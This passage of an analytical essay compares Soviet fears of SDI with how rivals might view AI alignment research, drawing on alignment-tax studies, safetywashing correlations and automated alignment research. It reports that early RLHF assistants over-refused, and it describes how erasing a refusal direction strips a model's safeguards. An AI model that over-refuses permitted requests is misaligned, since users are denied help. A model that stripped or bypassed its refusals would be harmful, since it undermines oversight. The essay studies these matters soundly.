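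Gorbachev replied on December 24 in a long handwritten letter that contains the fullest version of his argument. The official translation is in *U.S.S.R* (2022), a White House folder that the Reagan Library has put online. His argument went roughly as follows.

1. Reagan might personally have no wish for superiority, but the leaders of one country have to judge another's new weapons by the capabilities that development might produce.
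2. Only a country preparing for a first strike needs a space shield.
3. Space-strike weapons are "all-purpose weapons." Interceptors and beams that can destroy objects thousands of miles away can do so in space and from space, quickly and in large numbers.
4. Such weapons could destroy, within minutes, another country's centers for controlling satellites, along with the satellites it uses for monitoring, navigation and communication. Their only purpose could be to blind that country and prevent it from answering a nuclear attack.

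The fourth step is the most credible part of the letter, because SDI weapons could have hit satellites more easily than any other target. The second step is the weakest. In it, Gorbachev inferred an intention from a capability, after saying that intentions do not count. A country might want a shield out of fear, or because its president dislikes threatening to kill millions of people, as Reagan apparently did.

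Gorbachev's rule also has no obvious limit, because it condemns a research program for what its products might become, and nearly any advanced research might lead to something bad. He did not apply the rule to his own country either. In the same letter, he assured Reagan "very definitely" that the Soviet Union was not preparing its nuclear forces for a first strike, while arguing that the warheads on modern Soviet land-based missiles were as accurate and powerful as those on American Trident submarines. Someone drafting Reagan's reply wrote in a memo, now in the Reagan Library, that Gorbachev's first-strike argument was "simply not going to fly" in view of Soviet activities, and that the Americans could use it against him if he persisted.

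Gorbachev then welcomed Reagan's statement that the United States would not develop offensive weapons in space, and proposed that negotiators build on it. He defined offensive space weapons as all space-based weapons that can destroy targets in space and from space. A missile whose engines are still burning above the atmosphere is a target in space, so this definition covered every orbiting interceptor and laser in SDI. Under this definition, Shultz's idea of limiting space-strike weapons while keeping SDI would have been useless to the Soviets.

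At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev demanded that the United States confine SDI testing to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan acknowledged Gorbachev's concern that space-based weapons could destroy targets on the ground, but replied that this was not the purpose of SDI and that no weapons were more reliable, more effective or faster than ballistic missiles. The National Academy physicists agreed with him on reliability and effectiveness. He was wrong about speed, since a ballistic missile takes up to half an hour to arrive and light covers 1,000 km in about three milliseconds. In April 1986, a Soviet general, Batenin, had told a UN disarmament meeting that an attack from space could come in nanoseconds and leave the General Staff no time to make key decisions. Light would take milliseconds, but that would still leave no time for such decisions.

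Gorbachev returned to the subject at the Moscow summit in May 1988, arguing that SDI opened the way to space weapons that could hit targets on earth. Westwick's source is Gorbachev's memoirs, published years later, which are weaker evidence than a letter or a transcript.

### What the Soviet state did

The internal papers show a slower and less frightened reaction than the letters suggest. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War* draws mainly on the archive of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry from 1974 to 1990. Kataev's notes cover about 20 meetings that the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons development, held in the third quarter of 1983. None dealt with anything Podvig could link to Reagan's plan. In August 1983, the Soviets proposed a treaty banning space weapons and stopped testing their own anti-satellite weapon,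 but Podvig considers both steps a continuation of earlier efforts.

The commission did ask for an assessment of beam weapons. Evgeny Velikhov, a plasma physicist who advised the leadership, chaired a panel of scientists, officers and industry representatives, which concluded that no one was likely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000. The Soviets had already tried to develop lasers for missile defense in a large 1970s program, Terra-3, which they closed in 1978 because the lasers could not destroy a warhead. Even so, internal reports recommended more research on beams, and Podvig thinks these recommendations may have helped the arms industry make its case.

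On July 15, 1985, the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved two large programs planned by the industry, D-20 for ground-based defenses and SK-1000 for space. The programs did not commit the country to deployment, but were meant to create a technical base by 1995 in case deployment became necessary. SK-1000 included research on weapons for attacking targets on earth from space, which Moscow was accusing the Americans of pursuing. Five weeks earlier, Gorbachev had written to Reagan that the Soviet Union "does not develop attack space weapons."

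Most of the SK-1000 projects were paper studies, so he could have defended them as research rather than development. But he had refused to accept that distinction from Reagan. In the June letter, he dismissed the American argument that nobody could verify a ban on research, on the grounds that SDI was a federal program aimed directly at developing attack space weapons.

Two more programs followed in 1987. The Politburo had asked for proposals to counter an American shield two days after the Reykjavik summit ended.

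| Program | Approved | Main contents | What it could counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-20 | July 1985 | Ground-based missile defenses for Moscow, other important centers and missile silos | American missiles |
| SK-1000 | July 1985 | Anti-satellite weapons, research on space-based missile defense and space-strike weapons, hardening of military satellites, nearly all Soviet launchers and satellites | SDI satellites and American missiles |
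| Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") | August 1987 | Missiles better able to penetrate defenses, and better protection for silos | The shield, and attacks on silos |
| Kontseptsiya-R | Mid-1987 | Anti-satellite weapons launched from the ground and from aircraft, satellites to warn of attack, tracking of objects in space | SDI satellites |

Protivodeystviye included many ways to defeat a missile shield. One scheme would have given a heavy missile eight small second stages in place of one large one, so that the defense faced eight targets early in the flight. Others would have shortened the boost phase, coated missiles with heat-absorbing material, or let warheads glide and maneuver. Soviet planners put the cost of the anti-satellite program, Kontseptsiya-R, at about 5 percent of D-20's and less than 1 percent of SK-1000's. The government never deployed the Protivodeystviye countermeasures,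 because it intended them for use if arms control failed.

### Skif

Skif, the Soviet project that most resembled SDI, began in 1976, seven years before SDI, as an anti-satellite laser in orbit. It began alongside a sister project, Kaskad, which would have used interceptors. The title of the government's 1976 decision referred to weapons for combat "in space and from space." According to Westwick, the Energia design bureau drew up plans for battle stations armed with beams or interceptors, including one designed to strike the ground. Soviet engineers had therefore already considered such a weapon when they warned that the Americans might build one.

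By 1984, Skif had produced no hardware, because nobody had a laser suitable for space. That summer the Ministry of General Machine Building, which ran the Soviet missile and space industry, ordered a demonstration craft called Skif-D, with a laser borrowed from an aircraft program. The laser's power was about 1 megawatt, compared with 20 megawatts in Carter's example of a missile defense laser. Podvig finds no direct evidence that SDI caused the decision to build Skif-D. He thinks the most likely reason was that the giant Energiya rocket was almost ready to fly, and that SDI made lobbying easier.

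The July 1985 decisions sped up the project by requiring the industry to fly a craft in 1986, even if it was a mockup with little working equipment aboard. The craft, Skif-DM, also known as Polyus, weighed 80 tons, was 37 meters long and had no laser weapon. It carried a radar and a low-power laser for aiming, targets to release and track, and equipment to test whether a powerful gas laser could vent its exhaust without pushing the craft around.

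After Reykjavik, Soviet leaders saw the mission differently because they were asking the Americans to keep such tests out of space while preparing to carry one out themselves. In February 1987, a state commission canceled the tracking experiments and the exhaust test, and the Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment. On May 15, 1987, Energiya performed well, but a fault in the craft's guidance system left it facing the wrong way when it fired its engines, and it fell into the South Pacific. Work on a successor had stopped by September.

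Podvig thinks that Skif-DM's success would have harmed Soviet diplomacy more than its failure did. The cancellations show that Soviet leaders, though they knew what Skif-DM was and what they intended, understood that the Americans would judge it by what it might lead to.

### Fear, bargaining or propaganda

Westwick argues that fear of offensive use explains the gap in the Soviet position, since Soviet leaders could have dismissed a leaky shield but not a new class of weapons that gave almost no warning. He adds that Soviet doctrine had long linked offense and defense, and that the country remembered the surprise attack of 1941. He finds the same concern in the United States, where reports from the CIA and Argonne National Laboratory noted that weapons in space could attack the ground. Even before SDI, the Soviets had suggested that particle beams might count as weapons of mass destruction,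 which the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans from orbit. The US government replied that most of these weapons would be "point weapons" and so would not qualify.

Podvig hardly mentions this fear. In his account, the Soviet Union insisted on limiting SDI because it believed that neither country could safely cut its missiles while the other was free to build defenses. He notes that Moscow did not change its positions on strategic or medium-range missiles when the talks resumed, although a government willing to make concessions for limits on SDI would be expected to. The arms industry wanted money for its existing projects, and bundling nearly all Soviet space programs into SK-1000 made their funding more secure. The political leaders also wanted limits because they doubted they could control their own industry if an arms race in space began.

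The two accounts differ on when the Soviets relaxed. Podvig dates the change to 1987, when the countermeasure programs gave leaders the confidence to pursue cuts in offensive weapons. Early that year, Gorbachev stopped tying a treaty on medium-range missiles to SDI. At the Washington summit, he told Reagan to go ahead and deploy if he wanted to, adding, "I think you're wasting money." Westwick says Soviet opposition lasted until 1989, when Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze dropped the link between SDI and strategic arms cuts without the approval of the agencies that normally decided such things. By then the Americans had recognized that beam weapons were a long way off, and SDI was moving toward Brilliant Pebbles, which posed no threat to targets on the ground.

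Better missiles largely eased Soviet fears, which suggests that the Soviets mainly feared the shield, since a fear of the beams should have lasted until the beams were gone. Podvig has stronger evidence than Westwick because he uses internal plans with dates and budgets, while Westwick relies more on letters, recollections and what officials said in meetings. The end of Soviet opposition in 1989 also has a simpler explanation, since Gorbachev had by then replaced many of the people who had insisted on it.

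But Podvig's account does not explain why Gorbachev kept raising offensive use in private, or why Soviet negotiators asked for a separate ban on weapons that strike the ground. His earlier working paper, *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War* (Podvig 2013), goes a little further than the article. It states that SDI's reliance on components in space certainly convinced Soviet leaders that their worries about the American military space program were justified, a sentence the article omits.

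The fear and the lobbying came partly from the same offices. Westwick reports that the central analysis institute of the Ministry of General Machine Building was a prime source of what one Soviet laser scientist called "hotheads," who believed in the offensive potential of SDI. The same ministry ran Skif and SK-1000. An engineer who had worked on a battle station for years would find it easy to believe that the Americans could build one, and would also gain if his government believed it. Archival evidence is unlikely to distinguish the two motives, and the engineer himself may not have been able to.

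Another view is that the Soviet fear was propaganda. SDI divided Americans, and the Soviets lost little by attacking it. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Plan Stirs Soviet Fears of U.S. Arms Superiority*, published just after Reykjavik, the political scientist P. Edward Haley said that the Soviets knew they had a divisive issue and had focused all the attention on it, hoping for delay. Soviet offers often suited this purpose. The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, reported in *Moscow assails space plan* (1985) that Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, all conditional on the cancellation of SDI. He also toned down his criticism when it suited him. The National Security Archive (2005) notes that after Geneva he stressed the joint statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and played down the sharp disagreements over space weapons.

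In a June 1985 letter, Gorbachev denied that the Soviet fear of SDI was propaganda. Better evidence that the fear was sincere comes from March 1986, when he asked his own advisers whether they should be so afraid of SDI and told them to overcome their obsession with it. He would not have needed to do this if they had only been pretending. Sagdeev later said, "If Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it." The fixation also gave the Americans more leverage in negotiations, so a pretense would have been an odd thing to keep up for years. This evidence supports the sincerity of the fear, but it does not show that the Soviets feared offensive use in particular, so it does not fully support Westwick's explanation.

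Experts quoted by the Los Angeles Times suggested another Soviet fear. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a former State Department specialist on the Soviet Union, thought Moscow's most tangible worry was the broad technical advance SDI would bring to the West. James Woolsey, an adviser on strategic arms, gave the example of computers and sensors that could help Western armored forces against the much larger number of Warsaw Pact tanks. Such broad benefits from a protective program resemble the general usefulness of RLHF more than an orbiting laser does. But this account of Soviet motives is a guess by Americans. Gorbachev told Reagan that his objections had nothing to do with a fear of falling behind technologically, though he was unlikely to admit such a fear.

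### How much of the reaction came from added power

The Soviets would have objected strongly to SDI even if none of its parts could hit satellites or the ground, because they objected before they knew what the parts were. Reagan's speech named no technology, and Podvig reports that Moscow immediately accused the United States of trying to deny Soviet forces the ability to retaliate. The Soviet countermeasures also suggest concern about the shield itself, since spinning a missile or giving it eight second stages helps it penetrate a shield but does not protect a city from a laser.

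An American anti-satellite rocket is a rough example of developing the weapons without the shield. On November 13, 1984, the Air Force carried out the second test of the rocket, which was launched from a fighter aircraft. Two weeks later, the Soviet government ordered a similar weapon, Kontakt, for its MiG-31 fighter. Podvig calls this clearly a direct response and notes that the industry did not try to present it as an answer to SDI. Added power can therefore provoke a rival even without a loss of restraint, but this reaction was small, and few people outside the industry would have noticed it.

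Lost restraint probably accounts for about two-thirds to three-quarters of the Soviet diplomatic opposition to SDI, and added power for the rest, though added power's share could be as little as a tenth or as much as half. Most of that share probably comes from the threat to satellites. The programs Podvig describes include projects to harden Soviet satellites, but none to protect cities, airfields or command posts from beams. This is weak evidence, since weapons that destroy laser satellites would protect everything beneath them. The arms industry's interests probably influenced the Soviet weapons programs more than either fear did, because most of the projects in D-20 and SK-1000 existed before 1985, and the most expensive ones existed long before SDI.

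The division is partly artificial, because Gorbachev's best example belongs to both categories. Destroying an enemy's satellites is a new power, but the reason to fear it was that it would help a first strike succeed, so a Soviet planner had no need to treat the two categories separately.

The SDI case therefore gives the argument about alignment only moderate support for the idea that a tool's extra uses alarm a rival. The possible use of SDI components as weapons probably did not cause the Soviet objection, but it made the objection broader and harder to satisfy, since no promise about the shield could settle a complaint about its parts.

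Kataev's papers are mostly about programs, schedules and costs, and a decision to fund a laser does not record why each official voted for it. Gorbachev's letters to Reagan were meant to change Reagan's mind, so they contain the arguments Gorbachev thought might work. Podvig cites no internal document that ties a Soviet program to the fear that American lasers would strike Soviet territory. Such a document may exist, or officials may have discussed the fear without writing it down, or the fear may never have influenced a program.

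### Golden Dome

By 2008, when Westwick wrote, China had joined Russia in asking the United Nations to ban space weapons. The dispute sharpened in January 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered a new national missile defense, soon renamed Golden Dome. His executive order called for orbital interceptors that could destroy missiles during their boost phase, and for ways to defeat missile attacks before launch.

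In a joint statement on strategic stability in May 2025, China and Russia called the program deeply destabilizing. Their main complaint, which the Soviets had also made in March 1983, was that the United States was rejecting the link between offensive and defensive arms. They also alleged offensive uses, saying the program would encourage the development of weapons for destroying missiles and their supporting infrastructure before launch, and would expand the means of fighting in space, including interceptors in orbit. By fighting in space, they presumably meant to include attacks on satellites.

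The same month, Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for the Chinese foreign ministry, said that Golden Dome had strong offensive implications and raised the risk of turning space into a battlefield. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, responded more mildly, calling missile defense a sovereign matter for the United States and saying that events would require the two countries to resume talks on strategic stability. He may have been milder because Moscow was then negotiating with Washington over Ukraine.

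These complaints did not include lasers that burn cities. Gorbachev had to argue that a weapon described as purely defensive could be used to attack, and Reagan could answer that this was not its purpose. In 2025, China and Russia could base part of their charge on a stated purpose, because the American order called for defeating missiles before launch.

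## What experiments show about alignment training and capability

Soviet planners had to guess what an orbiting laser might do to their country because nobody had built one. Alignment methods already exist, so anyone with a model and a set of test questions can compare its scores before and after alignment training, as researchers have done since about 2021.

They usually report the alignment tax, the performance that a model loses through alignment training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

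alignment tax = score before alignment training − score after it

where the score comes from a broad set of tests. The tax is negative if the model improves, which is the result that should worry a rival government.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) warns that a model may do badly in a language because safety training harmed it or because it was always weak there, so the right baseline is the same model without the safety training. The prompt also affects scores. A pretrained model does much better when the prompt includes a few solved examples (few-shot prompting) than when it includes none (zero-shot prompting). If alignment training raises a model's zero-shot score but not its few-shot score, the training only drew out an ability the model already had. A gain that also appears with few-shot prompting is weak evidence of a new ability.

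### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the founding experiment, which OpenAI ran on GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked answers. The researchers used roughly 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, most of them from OpenAI's customers. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

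The contractors then compared answers to prompts from customers who had supplied no training data. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85 ± 3 percent of the time. The rate fell to 71 ± 4 percent when GPT-3 received a few-shot prompt that encouraged it to follow instructions. Two of the researchers had found this prompt in a competition in which each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3.

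These rates give a rough estimate of how much ability the training merely drew out. Under the formula that reward models use to predict preferences, a rate of 85 percent corresponds to a lead of about 1.7 points, and 71 percent to about 0.9. A prompt that took two people an hour each therefore closed about half the gap. The other half may be new ability, ability that a better prompt would have drawn out, or just a style the contractors liked.

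RLHF made the small InstructGPT much better at responding to users' requests, but it did not give the model the knowledge or judgment of the large GPT-3, which was roughly a hundred times its size. The small model beat the large one on requests from OpenAI's customers, about 57 percent of which were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short passage, the small InstructGPT scored 56 percent with few-shot prompting and the large GPT-3 scored 79 percent.

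RLHF also made the large model worse at several standard tests. The table gives few-shot scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuADv2 tests reading comprehension, and DROP contains questions about passages that require some counting or comparison.

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (percent correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 (F1, out of 100) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
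| DROP (F1, out of 100) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU, out of 100) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Alternating the reinforcement learning with more of the original training, in which the model predicts ordinary text, removed most of the loss in scores and did not noticeably lower the contractors' preference for the model. The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, a stronger penalty for drifting away from the starting model. On the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times the usual strength did not fully restore the scores.

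The fix worked less well without examples in the prompt. GPT-3's zero-shot score on DROP was 27.5, RLHF cut it to 13.1, and the fix raised it only to 15.2. The final model clearly beat GPT-3 on only one test in the table, HellaSwag. Since RLHF alone had lowered that score, the gain probably came from the additional pretraining rather than from human feedback. The table therefore gives little evidence that human feedback created abilities. However, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and follow instructions in French, although its training data contained very little of either. GPT-3 could do these things too, but it needed more careful prompting. On one of their sample questions about code, GPT-3 was correct about half the time.

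Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit equal to a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second. The supervised training that followed took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning 60, together less than 2 percent of the pretraining compute. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, investing more in alignment was more cost-effective than training a larger model. A rival with a comparable base model could do the same training with similarly little compute, so RLHF gives a state much less of a lead than the base model does.

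One result resembles the Soviet complaint that an American laser could be turned on another target. Ouyang and colleagues used software to score the toxicity of each model's text from 0 to 1. When the prompt asked for respectful language, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 0.20 and GPT-3 scored 0.23. When the prompt asked for biased language, InstructGPT scored 0.40 and GPT-3 scored 0.29. The same training made the model better at producing either respectful or toxic text on request. The researchers thought this tendency to follow instructions was perhaps their models' greatest limitation.

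### Small models paid and large models gained

Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI researchers, had looked for the alignment tax a little earlier. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found that modest interventions helped larger models more and did not hurt their performance.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) then tested full RLHF on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked with a model and saw two possible replies at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply, which taught the reward model what to avoid.

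The researchers averaged each model's accuracy over a set of standard tests of knowledge, common sense and story completion. Small models lost a good deal of accuracy after RLHF. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters gained accuracy on zero-shot tests and stayed about the same on few-shot tests. This is what one would expect if the training drew out abilities the large models already had, and the zero-shot gain shows that the models became easier to use more than it shows that they became more capable. The researchers cautioned that the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited small models less well.

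In larger models, RLHF also improved programming by drawing out an ability they already had. Bai and colleagues gave ordinary RLHF training, which contained hardly any code, to models that had already been trained on Python. The larger models then wrote more correct functions on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, while the smaller ones got worse. But the large base model did slightly better than the RLHF model when its prompt included a couple of code examples. When the prompt included buggy code, RLHF brought no advantage.

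"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" discusses whether RLHF teaches new skills or focuses a model on a subset of its existing behavior, and notes that the question may be ill-defined. For much of the training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from where they began. To make the question more precise, the paper suggests that behavior appearing while this relation holds may be behavior the model already had. The idea is attractive because it would replace an argument about prompts with a measurement. But it is still a guess, and a model might acquire a valuable skill while most of its outputs hardly changed.

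Training for helpfulness conflicted with training for harmlessness. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance at judging the other. Early versions of the assistant overlearned harmlessness and told users who expressed any displeasure to seek professional help. Models learn to refuse easily because they can score well by repeating that they cannot answer. Later in 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, and then an AI instead of a person judges which of two answers is less harmful. Anthropic reported that the resulting assistant explained its objections instead of evading questions. The method depends on a model that can apply the principles sensibly. In this case capability improved alignment, whereas a rival who feared alignment research would worry that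 alignment improves capability.

What companies call alignment training therefore combines training for helpfulness, which accounts for most of the measured capability gains, with training for harmlessness, which tends to reduce them. An orbiting laser could not be split this way, because the same beam could stop a missile or burn a satellite.

### What correlations across models can show

Another way to study dual character is to compare many models and ask whether the safer ones are also more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) did this for dozens of models. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, who coauthored the paper, later became proponents of MAIM.

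1. Collect each model's scores on about a dozen capability tests, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and put the scores on a common scale.
2. Find the weighted average that best captures how the models differ. This capabilities score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among 26 chat models.
3. Rank the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, with a higher safety score always meaning safer, and calculate how closely the rankings agree. Perfect agreement gives 100 percent, no relation gives 0, and a negative figure means that more capable models score as less safe.

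| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions, for research on oversight | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that elicit harmful answers | −31.4% |
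| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the correlation between math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, is 81.5 percent. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mainly track general capability, which lets companies present capability gains as progress on safety. These figures are rough because they come from only 26 models. A correlation of 62 percent is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 30 to 80 percent, and models from the same family are not really independent.

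A larger model trained on more data will usually score higher on both kinds of test, even if alignment training contributes nothing, so the high correlations do not show that alignment training makes models more capable. Ren and colleagues found that among base models, which had not been turned into chat assistants, the correlation between MT-Bench and capability was still 64.2 percent. Some of the best base models also beat many chat models on MT-Bench. Much of what people prefer in an answer therefore comes from the underlying model.

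Because alignment scores correlate with capability, a rival could not easily tell from test results whether a model had become safer or more capable. If an American laboratory reported higher alignment scores, that would be fairly good evidence of a stronger model but weak evidence of a safety advance.

The negative figures are a reason not to treat safety as a single thing. A more capable model knows more about dangerous biology because it knows more in general. Ren and colleagues also found that the chat models' confidence matched their accuracy less well than the base models' did, with calibration error 11.5 percent higher on average.

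The evidence for a connection is weaker still for agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), a later audit, compared models within each company and found that the correlation between capability and safety was positive for some companies and negative for others. On a scale from −1 to 1, it averaged −0.14 for misaligned behavior and +0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks. The audit describes both averages as near zero, though the second is a weak positive correlation. After an adjustment for capability, the company that made a model still had a large effect on its safety rank, which suggests that some companies put more effort into safety or are better at it. The sample was small, with capability scores for only 21 models in the jailbreak comparison. Half of the models that took one of the tests refused every harmful request, so that test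 could not distinguish among them.

### Reasoning models and agents

Since about 2024, much of the progress in AI has come from reasoning models, which developers train to work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Safety training has often reduced these models' abilities. *Safety Tax* (2025) studied models trained in two stages. The first stage improved their reasoning but made them more willing to give harmful answers. The second used examples of safe behavior to restore their caution, which reduced their reasoning accuracy. Training on a dataset of direct refusals lowered accuracy by what appear to be 15.16 percentage points in one model and 14.64 in another. A second dataset, from a related reasoning model, reduced harmful answers less than the refusals did in one of these models. *Safety Tax* concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning remained.

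A loss of 15 points is large. If it were typical and unavoidable, an alignment breakthrough of this kind would reassure a rival, because the safer model would be weaker. Papers disagree about whether such losses are unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which assumes the answer. It also cites a study in which RLHF lowered performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, where InstructGPT also did worse. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as whatever fall in reasoning performance occurs, and counts no tax if performance holds steady or rises. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds that the loss depends on the training and evaluation protocol, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.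 The InstructGPT fix, which recovered an entire 18-point loss on SQuADv2 when the prompt included examples, supports the view that the loss is not inevitable.

Researchers have since proposed several ways to reduce the tax.

- Teach safety through examples that call up what the model already knows about harm, or freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning while the safety training changes the rest. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews both approaches.
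- Remove from each safety update the part that would disturb performance on general text, as *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* proposes.
- Begin with a short course in safety reasoning, choose training examples of moderate difficulty and then apply reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. *SAVeR²* combines all three.
- Add synthetic text to the pretraining data, so that the model has better tendencies before any later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that this improved alignment and had a marginal effect on general capabilities.

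*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes the same aim in work on agents, which is shifting from only teaching them to refuse toward training them to be both safe and useful. One method combines refusals of harmful requests with worked examples of harmless ones. Another trains an agent to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user before taking sensitive actions. A third turns the agent's own failures into lessons, then filters them by several measures at once, including security, usefulness and excessive refusal.

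Researchers in this literature mostly try to minimize the ability a model loses in safety training, ideally to zero, and they seldom claim that the training will make it smarter. This is a considerable change from 2022, when Bai and colleagues wrote of an alignment "bonus." The reason is probably that the tasks differ. RLHF for helpfulness teaches a raw text predictor to answer questions, which leaves a lot of ability to draw out. The later methods begin with models that already answer questions well, and teach them when not to answer.

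### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a study in which AI agents did alignment research. Five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one of ten failures, such as deception, flattery or compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It then read the other agents' results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

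A new model's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The researchers combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In one example from Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison favors the agents because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

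The study measured capability only to screen out methods that reduced it. The researchers tested each model on general knowledge (MMLU), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and following instructions (IFEval). They rejected a method if the model's 95 percent confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. Methods got no credit for higher scores, so the agents had no reason to look for ones that added capability, and the researchers report no such gain.

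The gate is also fairly loose. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions where the original model gets 60 percent right, each confidence interval extends about 3 points either way, so a model could lose almost 6 points and still pass. This shows why Chen and colleagues claim only that the methods "largely" preserve capability. Anthropic goes further in its summary, saying the methods worked without degrading capability. Chen and colleagues warn that the methods may harm abilities they did not measure.

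They also ran an experiment closer to how companies build models. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used around 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65 percent on an audit of the ten failures, against 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This suggests that a weaker model can do a good part of the work of aligning a stronger one, at least for faults that people already know how to measure.

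In this study, the added capability lies more in the AI agents that did the research than in the models they trained. Their procedure is not limited to safety. If the scoring program rewarded mathematics or hacking instead of honesty, the same agents could look for ways to improve those skills, though the study did not test how well they would do. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers. Chen and colleagues suggest that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to obtain. A foreign intelligence service that saw thousands of agents running training experiments would find it hard to tell whether the work was for safety or capability.

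An earlier project came closer to the kind of alignment breakthrough that would matter most. It concerned scalable oversight, which is research on how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot fully judge. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and reported that they outperformed human researchers. A method that succeeds at this draws out more of the strong model's ability than its supervisor could have judged, so success in this kind of alignment research is nearly the same as drawing out capability. In a related criticism, Ren and colleagues argued in 2024 that many scalable oversight methods are repackaged ways to improve performance on mathematics and question answering.

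This is the best experimental support for the view that a future alignment breakthrough would, like RLHF, also increase capability. But the experiments used models that people can still check. No experiment on current models can settle whether the same methods would work on a system far more capable than its overseers.

### Interpretability and evaluation as sensors

Alignment's rough counterparts to SDI's sensors are interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and evaluation, the testing of what a model does.

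Evaluation has the clearer second use, because a test that can distinguish a better model from a worse one can also serve as a training target. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agents had something to improve only because other people had already written benchmarks for deception and flattery. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was intended to help experiments on how experts can get truthful answers from systems more able than themselves, but *Safety, or Just Capability?* uses it, together with MMLU, as a measure of capability. A better test is some help to anyone who builds models, but none of these studies measured how much capability a safety evaluation had added.

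The evidence for interpretability is thinner. Representation engineering, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, identifies patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to a concept such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. They reported that strengthening honesty raised a model's score on TruthfulQA. The model was otherwise unchanged, so it most likely already contained better answers than it gave, and the method again drew out an existing ability. The gain was measured on only one kind of question.

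A more troubling use is the removal of safeguards. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in the chat models they studied depended largely on a single direction in the models' internal activity. Increasing activity along that direction made a model refuse even harmless requests, and erasing the direction made it comply with harmful ones, with little effect on its other abilities. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study combined edits to the refusal direction with safety training to make models resist jailbreaks, but someone with a copy of a model's parameters could use the finding to remove refusals instead. *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that such results come from particular models and do not show that safety as a whole can simply be removed like a filter.

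## What releases, pauses and military uses show about alignment as a condition of use

The evidence on whether anyone would have dared to use a model without alignment training comes from the decisions of companies and governments. Experiments cannot show this, though they can measure how the training changes a model's scores.

### ChatGPT and the dispute over RLHF

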